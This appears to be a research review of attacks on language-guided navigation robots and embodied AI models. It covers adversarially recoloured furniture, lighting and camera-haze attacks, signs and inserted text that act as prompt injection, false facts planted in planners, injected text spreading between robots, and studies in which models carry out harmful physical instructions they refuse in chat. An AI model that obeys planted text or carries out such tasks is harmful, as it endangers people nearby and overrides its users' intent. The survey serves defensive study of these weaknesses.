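Here *p_i* is the probability that HAMT assigns to the attacker's *i*-th choice after making the earlier ones. The loss is zero when HAMT assigns each of these choices a probability of 1. A forced halt involves only one choice, STOP. Preparing one object for R2R took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor.

The same colours have to work with many instructions, because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask for or which way the robot will come. Colours that stop a robot on its way to the stairs might fail when the next user sends it to the kitchen. For each object, the researchers collected at least five instructions, each paired with a route past the same spot. They then tested the object with a new instruction and a different approach to the spot.

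The R2R test set contained 273 cases, with 68 objects in 39 buildings. In the halting test, HAMT stopped at the recoloured object in 75.98% of cases, compared with 0.98% when the furniture was unaltered. The researchers left out routes that already ended at the object, and the percentages match 155 and 2 cases out of 204. HAMT stopped in 98.28% of the examples used to choose the colours, so the attack was less effective on new instructions.

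In the route attack, HAMT's success rate on the user's instructions fell from 82.42% to 53.85%. It reached the attacker's destination in 21.61% of cases, compared with 3.66% without the attack. Failed routes rose from 48 to 126, but only 59 routes ended where the attacker wanted, so the attack was more effective for disrupting deliveries than for stealing them.

These figures leave out robots that get lost before they reach the object, because the researchers moved HAMT along the correct route to it. HAMT had also trained in the same buildings, so the study doesn't show how well the attack would work in a building new to it.

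In a smaller test with 147 cases, doubling the number of adjustments raised arrivals at the attacker's destination from 19.05% to 26.53%, but tripling it brought no further gain. The main tests allowed each colour value to change by up to 30% of its full range, but a 10% limit still produced arrivals in 16.33% of cases. Altering sofas and tables worked particularly well, probably because they are large. Whether the user's instruction mentioned the object made no detectable difference.

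### Why stopping is usually easier than steering

The agent makes the choice to stop while the object is close and fills much of its view. On a detour, the object may be out of sight for the later choices, and each one is another chance for the attack to fail. As a rough illustration, suppose the attack gets each choice right 76% of the time and the detour takes four moves and a STOP:

$$0.76^5 \approx 0.25$$

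This is close to the measured 22%, though partly by luck, because the study gives no success rate for individual moves.

Much of the difficulty for the attacker is in making the robot stop at the chosen destination. On R2R, HAMT reached the attacker's destination at some point in 38.46% of cases but stopped there in only 21.61%. On the longer RxR routes, it reached the destination in 78.74% of cases and stopped there in 20.47%. Without the attack, it reached the same places in 35.43% of the RxR cases. A thief waiting at the destination may only need the robot to pass by, so the stopping rate understates the risk of theft.

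The RxR results also show that making a robot stop isn't always easier than redirecting it. The stopping attack raised the share of cases in which HAMT stopped at the altered object from 14.17% to 25.20%, or 11 percentage points, while the route attack raised arrivals at the attacker's destination by 15 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on long routes learns not to stop early, which would make it harder to halt partway. RxR routes average about 10.5 steps, and the attack tried to end them between steps four and six.

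An attack on LM-Nav, a different kind of system, confirms that it is easier to get a robot off its route than to send it somewhere in particular. LM-Nav plans outdoor routes on a stored map made of photographs. It picks the landmarks out of an instruction, such as a stop sign or a white truck, and looks for photographs that match them. In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) changed some of the stored photographs too slightly for people to notice, but LM-Nav's model matched them to the wrong landmarks.

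The attack changed the destination in all 20 tests. LM-Nav reached the attacker's chosen place in nine of ten tests on one map but three of ten on the other. LM-Nav adds up its matching scores for all the landmarks, so it sometimes went back to an earlier landmark that had a high score.

### Lights that change at the wrong moment

Recoloured furniture may look odd, and choosing the colours requires access to the model's weights. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, avoided both problems by changing the lighting instead. They tested two agents, SPOC and FLaRe, in simulated homes. Each instruction gave a goal but no route: find a type of object, fetch one, or visit every room.

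In the first version of the attack, the brightness stays the same throughout each run of the task. The attacker runs the task once with slightly brighter light and once with slightly dimmer light, and normally continues from whichever setting keeps the agent further from its goal. The comparison gives more weight to distance near the end of the task, when the agent has less chance to recover. The attacker stops when the agent fails or the attempts run out.

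The second version also switches the light on and off. Before each step, the simulator computes which way the agent would turn with the light on and with it off, and the attacker switches the light if this would turn the agent further from the goal.

The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed in normal light but failed under the attack.

| Agent and task | Random brightness | Chosen brightness | Chosen brightness and switching |
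|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23.23% | 60.38% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75.00% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 23.75% | 52.44% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12.20% | 47.27% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17.27% | 68.81% | 93.58% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15.08% | 57.48% | 74.80% |

The first column is closest to what someone with a dimmer switch and no knowledge of the robot could achieve. The highest rates require a flickering light. With unlimited switches per task, the attack on SPOC's search for objects succeeded 96.23% of the time. The same number of switches at random moments still succeeded 85.85% of the time, so precise timing wasn't essential. With no more than three switches per task, the attack succeeded 65.09% of the time. People in the room would notice the flickering, but the room might be empty at night.

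The search also gives the attacker repeated chances to benefit from luck. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failing a task that it has just completed, with no change in the light. The chance of at least one failure in 20 further runs is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The agents' results probably vary between runs. The three percentages for SPOC's search for objects can't all come from the same number of completed tasks, which suggests that the set of tasks it completed in normal light changed. A fair comparison would repeat each task just as often in normal light, but the study has no such control. The 100% rate for fetching may be based on as few as eight tasks, because the 75.00% in the same row also comes from a small group.

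The lighting attack is black-box, but the attacker must still know the agent's position, heading and goal, and be able to rerun the same task. The attacker also controls one light for the whole home. A real attacker might control only a single lamp while daylight comes in through a window, and couldn't see how the robot would react to both light settings before choosing one.

### Haze on the camera images

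The third attack changes the pictures after the camera has taken them. In Li and Jiang's study, AdvNav adds a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, resembling haze or dust on the lens, to every picture the agent receives. It doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the probability that the agent gives to each action, which a commercial robot may not reveal. It also uses the final scores for the route, so the attacker has to know where the route should have ended.

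The attack searches for a separate pattern for each instruction. In each round, it tries ten patterns and measures how far each one leaves the agent from its goal and how inefficient the route becomes. If the agent stays on its route, the search checks whether the pattern made a wrong action more likely. It adds the most disruptive pattern to the haze and combines the best ones to produce new candidates. The search can run for up to 20 rounds, but averaged 6.77 against HAMT, at about 32 seconds each.

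The AdvNav attack made HAMT fail 49.70% of the instructions it had completed when not attacked, in a test with 2,349 instructions in 11 unfamiliar buildings. The attack succeeded more often against MapGPT, which leaves navigation decisions to a general-purpose model. Its success rate was 65.96% with Qwen3-VL and 87.30% with GPT-4V. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so the highest figure is weak evidence about current models.

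The MapGPT results are also less reliable. They come from a sample of 165 instructions, and the success rates for different attacks on the same version of MapGPT don't all match the same set of completed routes. This suggests that MapGPT's results varied between runs, which would again favour an attack that makes repeated attempts. The HAMT results don't have this problem.

The two designs had different weaknesses. A uniform change in brightness made HAMT fail only 7.67% of the instructions it had completed, compared with 48.60% for MapGPT with Qwen3-VL and 55.26% with GPT-4V. A black patch covering part of the picture succeeded more often against HAMT (38.74%) than against either version of MapGPT (17.78% and 27.40%). Developers therefore can't assume that protection designed for one model will work for another.

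Someone who can alter a robot's camera stream could black it out, so haze is useful to an attacker mainly because an operator watching the pictures is less likely to notice it. A transparent film on the lens might have a similar effect without access to the software, but Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker would have to touch the robot first. AdvNav's pattern was digital, so the study doesn't show that real dust or film would work.

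### What each attacker needs

The attacks require quite different kinds of access, so their success rates don't show which is the greater threat.

| Study | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Physical robot tested? | Defence tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Colours on one object | Model weights, a 3D scan, sample instructions and routes | No | No |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | Brightness of one light | The robot's position, heading and goal, and repeated runs | No | No |
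| Li and Jiang | Every camera picture | Access to the camera stream, action probabilities, route scores and repeated runs | No | No |
| Islam and colleagues | Photographs in a stored map | Access to the map and the weights of its image-matching model | No | Yes, a detector |

The furniture attack is probably the most practical one in a known building if the robot uses a model with published weights, because the attacker can do all the calculations beforehand and doesn't have to touch the robot. They still need an accurate scan and a way to recolour the object or replace it with a prepared copy. A sign that the robot can read would take much less preparation.

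An attacker may not always need the exact model a robot uses. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), a study of robot arms, describes a patch that also disrupted models it hadn't been designed on. It also reports that moving the unchanged patch to another object moved the disruption there. *UniTexture* (2026) designs a single surface for one object to work across a set of robot-arm tasks. Neither result shows that a patch would transfer between navigation models, but they make it more plausible that one attack could work on more than one system or task.

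### From rendered scenes to real rooms

The furniture attack depends on computer-rendered images of rooms, which are less detailed than the photographs HAMT normally receives. Yang and colleagues found that, without an attack, HAMT's success rate on R2R was 75.61% with photographs and 69.64% with rendered images. This drop is much smaller than the effect of the altered furniture, so poor rendering can't explain the attack's success. The comparison doesn't show that the colours would still work if they were printed on fabric and photographed in a real room.

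The viewing angle is probably a bigger obstacle. HAMT reached the attacker's destination in 4.08% of cases when the researchers chose the colours using the view from only one position, and in 19.05% when they used three. R2R agents jump between fixed points, so the attacker knows exactly where the camera will be, whereas a real robot can approach from anywhere.

Camera height changes the view as well. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran navigation models on simulated humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots and found that performance varied mainly because the robots' cameras were at different heights. Colours designed for R2R's standing-height pictures might not mislead a four-legged robot that sees the sofa from knee height.

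The same study found that success rates fell by 34% in relative terms when existing models controlled robots with realistic movement. A robot may get stuck or fall before it reaches the altered object, or approach it from an angle the attacker didn't expect, which would make an attack less predictable.

Yang and colleagues argue that their attack might transfer to real robots, partly because navigation skills have. They cite *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020), which tested an agent in a real office and in a digital copy of it. The agent succeeded on 55.9% of instructions in simulation. On the robot, it succeeded on 46.8% with a map and navigation graph made in advance, and on 22.5% without any earlier mapping. This is weak evidence that the attack would transfer, because a robot can recognise a doorway under many conditions,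 whereas a colour pattern may work only under the conditions it was designed for.

An attacker can design a pattern to keep working when the robot's view changes. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* describes a technique that simulates rotation, scaling and blurring while choosing the pattern. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) presents patches designed from many viewpoints, with adjustable transparency to make them look more natural. The target was an agent that searches for a type of object and doesn't have to follow a written route.

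Tests on real robot arms show that printed patterns can disrupt robots outside simulation. Both printed patches tested in *One Patch, Many Policies* disrupted a real robot's handling tasks. However, an arm's camera has a steadier view of the pattern than a moving robot's camera would.

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary faults such as blur, darkness and lost images, with no attacker choosing them. In a small laboratory trial of robot navigation, two agents each reached the goal in 25 steps under normal conditions. Under low light with camera noise, Uni-NaVid, which relies on a colour camera, failed, while ETPNav, which also measures distances with a depth sensor, reached the goal in 50 steps. An attacker might therefore be able to disable some robots by turning off the lights, without calculating anything.

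### Defences

Only the study of LM-Nav tested a defence against its own attack. Islam and colleagues found that adding a tiny amount of random noise to an altered photograph causes an unusually large change in the model's representation of it. Their detector adds noise to each photograph and measures this change. It classified 96.3% of photographs correctly in a test with equal numbers of altered and unaltered ones.

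That accuracy may not be enough for a large map. If the detector wrongly flagged 3.7% of unaltered places, a map with 278 clean places would produce about ten false alarms. The researchers also warn that the right amount of noise may differ between datasets, and they didn't test an attacker who designs pictures to pass the check. A recoloured sofa is a harder case, because the strange pattern is physically in the room and the camera records it accurately.

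Developers can also train agents on damaged pictures, as Jiang and colleagues did with ETPNav, using blur, glare, darkness and other faults. In simulation, the best version kept an average of 94% of its normal success rate when the colour pictures were damaged. In the laboratory trial, the training shortened the agent's route in noisy low light from 50 steps to 42. This should help against crude changes in lighting, but an attacker could search for a change that the training didn't cover. The researchers plan to add such adaptive attacks to their tests.

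A depth sensor offers some protection against recoloured furniture, because new colours don't change its shape. The sensor can show the robot where it has room to move, but the robot may still need colour images to tell which door an instruction refers to. The sensor can also fail. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the depth readings of L3MVN, an agent that searches for objects, the agent's success rate dropped from 50% to 2%.

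## Signs and inserted text that the robot takes as commands

A recoloured sofa misleads a robot only if its colours work against that robot's model and from the camera's position. Signs are better suited to prompt injection because a robot that can read will recognise the words from many angles. In experiments, inserted text has changed which roof a simulated drone landed on and made a model direct a small vehicle towards an obstacle. The risk is real, although some of the published success rates measure less than they seem to.

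### Why the model mixes up information and orders

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the kind of model these robots use as

$$y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))$$

*I* is the camera image, *p* is the written prompt and *y* is the model's output. The prompt contains the user's request and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The functions *f_v* and *f_t* convert the image and the prompt into the same kind of numerical representation, and the language model *f_l* processes them together. If the image contains a sign, its words reach *f_l* alongside the user's. The formula gives the user's words no more authority than the sign's. The model has to learn from training which text to obey, and it doesn't learn this reliably.

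A robot has to act on some of the writing around it, even though that writing comes from strangers. A notice that a corridor is closed should change the robot's route, and a self-driving car has to obey a road worker with a stop sign.

Text can also mislead a robot without giving an order, for example by describing a blocked corridor as clear. A model trained to take orders only from its user could still rely on the false description, because it needs information about the building from sources other than the user.

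### A sign held up to a police drone

In the scenario that opens *CHAI*, a police officer sends a drone to look for a getaway car, and someone holds up a sign with different instructions. If the drone follows the sign, it might stop searching, land somewhere hostile, or restart in mid-air and fall.

The researchers tested three related situations, using GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5, both from 2024:

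- In an emergency landing, a drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- In a driving test with a system called DriveLM, a car should wait for pedestrians. The sign is meant to make it move or turn.
- In aerial tracking with a system called CloudTrack, a police drone looks for a missing patrol car. The attacker puts a label on an ordinary car.

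The attacker can't touch the robot or see inside its model, but can test signs on the model beforehand. A program searched for wording and colours for the signs that worked across a set of pictures. With GPT-4o, the resulting signs succeeded in 72.8% of landing pictures and 81.8% of driving pictures. The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for tracking, but its results table gives 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL, so the lower figures are safer to use.

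The next table shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer on pictures that the search had not used.

| Test | GPT-4o: no sign / sign | InternVL: no sign / sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% / 71.4% | 21.9% / 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% / 81.9% | 33.1% / 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% / 91.0% | 15.0% / 66.5% |

With GPT-4o, the signs worked almost as well on new pictures as on the old ones. The success rates for InternVL overstate the signs' effect, because in the driving test InternVL already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without a sign.

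Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing test as a simulated flight, in which the drone's view changed as it moved. The drone always chose the safe roof without the sign, but went to the unsafe one in 92% of runs once the sign was added.

Plain signs often failed. In two examples, someone held up a sign telling the car to drive on, and GPT-4o correctly kept the car waiting for the pedestrians. One of these signs worked after the researchers changed its colours but not its wording. In a larger test on GPT-4o, plain-coloured signs with phrases from the search succeeded in 25.5% of landing cases, compared with 72.8% for the full method. In tracking, the figures were much closer, at 86.5% and 92.0%.

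The wording mattered more than the colours. Signs with poorly chosen words but optimised colours succeeded in only 6.3% of landing cases and never in tracking. Someone who writes a sign on the spot is therefore much less likely to succeed than an attacker who has prepared one using the same model.

The study also assumes that the attacker knows the system prompt. The researchers argue that product documents or leaks often reveal it. This is plausible for a mass-market robot, but a police force could keep its drone's prompt secret. The assumption probably matters most in tracking, where the attacker needs to know which car the police want to find to write a useful label.

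### Printed signs in front of a real vehicle

For the physical test, the researchers placed a second small vehicle in front of a robotic one, so the correct decision was to stop. They attached a printed sign to the obstacle or put it nearby, and varied the lighting and positions. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL chose to drive on in 54.3% and 42.1% of cases, compared with 17.4% without a sign.

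These percentages count decisions based on photographs from the vehicle's camera, so they don't show how often it would have hit the obstacle. A separate collision check might have stopped it. The tests without an attack also had no sign or support, rather than a blank or harmless sign, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the sign's presence. But GPT-4o's written reasoning suggests that the words were responsible. It described the obstacle and mentioned a possible collision, then cited the sign as evidence that driving on was safe.

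### Text added to a navigation agent's input

*PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to vision-and-language navigation. It targets agents that follow natural-language instructions, and adds text to their written input rather than using signs. The attacker needs access to a channel that carries text to the agent, and refines the text beforehand on a similar system.

The attack is designed to make a navigation agent fail or take a worse route, without sending it anywhere in particular. Against NavGPT, the indoor target, the attack success rate was 75% whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 chose the route. Against an outdoor agent that plans drone flights, it was 100%. The paper's headline figure of 87.5% is the average of the indoor and outdoor rates.

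| Agent | SPL: clean / attacked | Navigation error: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| NavGPT with GPT-3.5 | 14.30% / 3.56% | 8.49 / 8.76 |
| NavGPT with GPT-4 | 20% / 5.63% | 7.07 / 9.51 |

Navigation error is a distance, so lower is better. The attack hardly changed it for the GPT-3.5 agent, which already navigated poorly. The GPT-4 results are better evidence of harm, because the error rose by about a third.

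The 75% is hard to interpret. The researchers count an attack as successful when it changes SPL by more than a threshold, set at five standard deviations. On a route that the agent already fails, SPL can't fall any further. Suppose the figure meant that SPL fell on 75% of all routes. The clean GPT-3.5 agent would have to complete at least those routes, with an average SPL on them of no more than

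$$\frac{14.30\%}{0.75} \approx 19\%$$

The agent's paths would then average more than five times the shortest length, which is unlikely. The 75% may instead cover only routes that the agent normally completes, or it may be the share of inserted texts that lowered the average over many routes. The paper doesn't make clear which.

The outdoor result of 100% would also include small detours, because the clean agent always succeeded and the researchers therefore counted any deviation as a complete failure. The attack still had a large effect, raising navigation error from 0 to 81.55.

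*PINA* did not include a comparison with harmless text of the same length, which could also confuse an agent. In a later study of household and tabletop robots, harmless text matched to an inserted command cut success on ordinary tasks from 45.33% to 18.00% in one of three environments, but had almost no effect in another. Some of the damage in *PINA* might therefore come from giving the agent more text to read, regardless of its content.

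### Writing on walls, tables and floors

Text in a room can also make a robot start a task that the user never requested. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 3,957 harmful tasks in simulated homes. They digitally added text to a wall, table, floor or the camera lens, and checked whether the model would plan the harmful action.

The attack succeeded in 75% of cases with Qwen3-VL, 59% with GPT-4o, 56% with Gemini 2.0, 32% with DeepSeek-VL2, 30% with GLM-4.5 and 21% with Claude 3.5. The location of the text made little difference, with success rates between 73.6% and 75.2% on Qwen3-VL.

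Harmful requests whose wording had not been optimised succeeded in 29% of cases when given directly to the model and in 57% when the same text appeared in the scene. A likely explanation is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests from users, but this training covers text in images less well. A robot that refuses a harmful order from its user might therefore carry out the same order if it is written on a wall.

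Text in the scene also interfered with ordinary tasks. The share of tasks planned correctly fell from 60% to 14% for Qwen3-VL and from 53% to 13% for GPT-4o. The paper lists GPT-4o's drop as 56.6%, but these figures give a relative drop of about 75%. The weaker models started with lower scores, so they had less room to fall. DeepSeek-VL2 went from 12% to 10%.

These results probably overstate the danger to a real home. A program could read 91.4% of the inserted texts, but a robot might see a real notice at an angle or in poor light. The researchers did not test a physical robot. They used GPT-4o to score success from the model's response, and a harmful plan may still fail when a robot tries to carry it out.

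### False facts can work where orders fail

Many robots turn what their sensors detect into a written list of objects, locations and completed steps, which a language model uses for planning. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed entries in this list without adding commands or altering the user's instruction. For example, a false entry about an object could make the model choose the wrong one.

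This study included harmless text as a control. It also measured separately how often the model's plan adopted the attacker's goal and how often the robot achieved that goal. The table gives both results for simulated homes, using only tasks that the robot completed when it was not attacked.

| Model | Inserted command: planned / achieved | False facts: planned / achieved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.5% / 37.5% | 100% / 48.1% |
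| GPT-5.6-luna | 6.7% / 6.7% | 47.6% / 34.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 5.8% / 4.9% | 100% / 50.5% |

Two of these 2026 models mostly resisted the inserted commands, although commands still changed the plan of one of them, GPT-5.6-luna, in 81.0% of cases in a test with a robot arm. Both models often treated the false facts as true, so training a model to ignore orders from strangers would probably solve only part of the problem.

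Averaged over all three environments, false facts changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plan in 99.1% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 45.8%. A changed plan can fail because an object is out of reach or because the plan leaves out a necessary step. Studies that count only changed plans can therefore considerably exaggerate the physical effect.

In one demonstration, a real humanoid robot had to walk a set route and return to its starting point. When the description of the room it was given contained false information, the robot left the route partway and went towards a computer. The researchers typed the description by hand because the planning model received no camera images. This shows that false text can divert a physical robot, but not that an attacker could get such text into the robot's description of its surroundings.

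The study assumes that the attacker can change some of the entries but doesn't show how. A misleading label might be one way. In *CHAI*'s tracking test, the label gave the drone false information about a car rather than an order.

### From one robot to another

Text that one robot reads can also change what another robot does. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026), simulated kitchen robots share one language model, GPT-4o-mini, which receives all their observations in a single prompt and chooses each robot's action. The researchers inserted text into one robot's observations, as if that robot had read a notice telling it to break a mug and an egg.

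With two robots, text seen by the first made the second try to break something in all five runs, but text seen by the second never affected the first. With three robots, text seen by the first affected each of the others in three of five runs, while text seen by the last affected neither of the other two.

Nagaraja and colleagues say the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it reaches the second robot's text. This doesn't fit their description of the system, in which the model receives every observation before it produces any action. Another result suggests the model tends to give the extra job to a robot later in the list. When both robots' observations contained the text, the second robot averaged 7.2 harmful actions and the first averaged 2.4.

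Giving each robot a separate call to the model stopped the spread in this test. The second robot acted on the first robot's text in three of five runs with a shared call and in none of five with separate calls. Five runs are very few, but the second robot had also acted on the first robot's text in all five shared-call runs of the earlier test. The combined difference, eight of ten runs against none of five, is unlikely to be chance.

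Separate calls did not protect the robot that had read the text. The robots also still shared a planner and a memory. In one of five runs, a text designed to exploit this made the second robot break the egg after it had finished its own task. In four of the five runs, the second robot's written reasoning included a danger it had not observed, even while it was doing its job correctly. A monitor that compares a robot's reasons with what the robot has observed might detect the attack at this stage.

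The study didn't test robots that run their own models and message each other. These robots wouldn't share a prompt, but a misled robot could pass the attacker's text to another in a message. The researchers regard their success rates as an upper limit because the inserted text bypassed the camera.

Tests with a single robot suggest that inserted text is less effective at making a robot carry out a long plan. When the text arrived as an observation, the robot completed an average of 63% of a two-action goal, but only 15% of one that required four actions in order. When the text was in the task instruction, which the planner also reads, the robot completed 45% of the longer goal. An attacker could therefore probably use a sign to divert a robot briefly more easily than to guide it through a building, whereas access to the instruction channel is more dangerous.

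In 10 of 80 single-robot runs, the robot completed both its own task and the attacker's. A supervisor who checked only whether the robot had finished its own task would have missed these attacks.

### Defences against inserted text

The defences tested so far are mostly weak, apart from separate calls, which solve a narrower problem.

| Defence | What the attack achieves | Success without defence | Success with defence |
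|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the original goal | NavGPT navigates worse | 75% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content | Model plans a harmful task | 75% | 52% |
| SAP, another defence | Model plans a harmful task | 75% | 65% |
| Separate calls | Second robot acts on the first robot's text | 60% | 0% |

The reminder may have changed the outcome of only one test case. Liu, He and colleagues don't say how many cases they used, but all their success rates in the main NavGPT comparison fit 16 cases after rounding. This is only an estimate, because two figures from another test in the paper don't fit 16. If it is right, the drop from 75% to 68.8% would be from 12 cases to 11. SPL recovered from 3.56% to 5.49%, still well below the clean agent's 14.30%.

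Qwen3Guard cut the success rate of unoptimised text in the simulated homes from 57% to 18%, and SAP cut it to 37%, but Li, Kang and colleagues' optimised text got past both defences much more often. A content filter also checks for harmful requests, so it is unlikely to flag a notice that sends a robot to the wrong room or wrongly labels a roof as safe.

Burbano and colleagues tested no defence, but they explain why two obvious ones have limited use. Accepting instructions only from people the robot can identify could work in a household, but not on a street or in a disaster area, where a stranger may need to warn it. Turning off text recognition would stop the robot from reading malicious signs, but also the signs it needs. They conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its task and surroundings.

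That judgement is difficult because the robot makes it with the same model that the text is meant to mislead. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose recording where each piece of information came from and checking it against other sources, though they haven't tested this. A robot could then treat a claim on a sign as unconfirmed until its sensors supported it. It could use a depth sensor to check a claim that a corridor is clear, but not to check whether a notice closing the corridor is genuine.

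A useful defence must also let the robot respond to genuine signs. None of these studies measured whether the robot still did so, so a filter that blocked all text in the surroundings would have done very well in their tests. A fairer test would put malicious, harmless and useful signs along the same routes, and count how often the robot was misled and how often it ignored a sign it should have followed.

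## Harmful instructions that the robot carries out

A robot can also do harm by doing exactly what it is told. The harmful instruction may come from the owner, a visitor or someone who has gained access to the owner's phone. The first protection is for the robot to refuse it.

In *BadNAVer*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether navigation agents refuse harmful instructions. The agents mostly complied, even when the instructions were worded plainly.

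### Two hundred harmful requests

The researchers wrote 200 requests, 50 in each of four groups: physical harm, privacy violation, property damage and misleading behaviour. One physical-harm request was for the robot to rush at a crawling baby, and one privacy request was for it to wait outside a bathroom to watch somebody shower.

They tested the requests on MapGPT with five general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier. They used an image generator to add the people and objects in the requests to the R2R scenes. They tried each request on two routes, for 400 trials per model. The table shows how often plainly worded requests succeeded.

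| Model | Physical harm | Privacy violation | Property damage | Misleading behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 100% | 90% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% | 93% | 94% | 95% | 94.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% | 94.3% |
| InternVL3 | 81% | 99% | 86% | 90% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86% | 88% | 75% | 93% | 85.5% |

Attempts to bypass the models' safeguards did not reliably succeed more often than these plain requests, and some succeeded much less often. Openly violent requests worked about as often as subtler ones, with success across all five models averaging 91.2% for physical harm and 93.2% for privacy violation. If the models' responses had depended on how dangerous a request was, the violent requests should have failed more often.

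### What counted as success

The attack success rates are higher than the rates at which even the best navigation agents complete ordinary routes, which suggests that they reflect agents' willingness to follow harmful instructions more than their success in carrying them out. Lyu and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of attempts that succeeded, but do not say what counted as success. Their assessment relied largely on the reasoning the agent wrote before each move.

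Two human raters checked a sample of 150 of these written thoughts. They judged that 44 of the 50 plain requests in the sample had succeeded, which supports the automatic results. But their average harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), ranged from only 1.8 to 3.1 across the different models and types of request, and from 2.4 to 3.1 for plain requests.

The moderate scores make sense given how little the agent could do. In R2R, an agent can't speed up, push or hit anyone, so one that agrees to rush at a baby makes the same move as one that walks calmly in that direction. But an agent can violate someone's privacy just by going to the bathroom door and stopping there, so the experiment is better evidence of a danger to privacy than of a danger of injury.

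A robot that quietly watches someone in the shower does serious harm, even if neither the request nor its reasoning sounds violent. The harmfulness scores don't reflect this. GPT-4o-mini, which scored the full set of trials, rated physical harm and property damage higher, and Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the aggressive verbs in those requests.

The researchers also ran 15 trials each with Gemini 2.0 and InternVL3 on a physical robot. The attack succeeded in 11 trials with Gemini and all 15 with InternVL3. All five plain requests to each model succeeded, but with so few trials, the true refusal rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, even if the trials were independent. The physical trials show that a real robot can act on these requests, but there are too few to estimate how often it would.

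### Harmless to print, harmful to act on

Most of the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests concerns text, such as instructions for making a poison, which can be dangerous in itself. But the danger of telling a robot to drive forward quickly depends on its surroundings, such as whether a child is in the way. The robot's answer may be only the number of the next viewpoint, which contains no harmful words for a filter to catch.

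Google DeepMind (2026) considers the usual content risks low for its robot model Gemini Robotics On-Device, because the model outputs physical actions and no text. This reasoning covers offensive or dangerous writing, but not whether the actions are safe. The company therefore recommends pairing the model with another that can judge what a task means. It reports testing the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, so its evaluation does not cover the risks of mobile ones.

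A filter that reads only the instruction can miss the harm too. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found that people recognised the harmful purpose in 82% of requests that only implied it, while three text filters each flagged at most 6%. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that no content filter can undo a physical action, so a mistake matters more on a robot.

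A model may also refuse a harmful instruction in conversation but comply when controlling a robot. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, gave GPT-6 Astra control of a small robot arm and three dangerous household tasks, including putting a knife in a basket of toys. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. When Grover showed it the same camera pictures and first asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it refused all 15 times. It agreed to all 15 harmless versions of the tasks.

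The software connecting the model to the arm repeatedly prompted the model for the next movement towards the user's goal. The model could give up if a goal was impossible, but the software never prompted it to consider whether the goal was acceptable. Possible harm came up in only three of the model's 464 recorded decisions, and each time the model went straight back to the task. Grover didn't test other versions of the software, so the lack of such a prompt is a likely but unproven explanation for why the model followed harmful instructions.

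### How the models of 2026 do

In SafeAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark, agents rejected only 5–10% of hazardous household instructions, according to the review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusals That Bend* that a more recent planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, refused 846 of 1,121 unsafe tasks (75%) when given written safety rules. Its refusals were least stable when the instruction and the scene each looked harmless alone but were dangerous together. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved.

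Models refuse dangerous requests much less often when they also control the robot's movements. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from 2026 five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for written instructions, but only 19% when they controlled a simulated robot arm through its gripper positions.

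The models often failed to recognise objects in the camera pictures, but this explains only part of the drop, since telling them what the objects were did not help. For the burner, a toaster and a battery placed in water, models asked for a written plan refused in 172 of 210 cases. The models controlling the arm were given the same list of objects and never refused any of these three tasks.

Tests on a real robot gave similar results. Six models refused 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the gripper's position. Three of them were also tested controlling the joints directly, and refused 41% of those 252 trials. Most models refused only the tasks that looked obviously wrong, especially stabbing a baby doll. They almost never refused the burner task, and in the 174 runs where they went ahead with it, none mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion.

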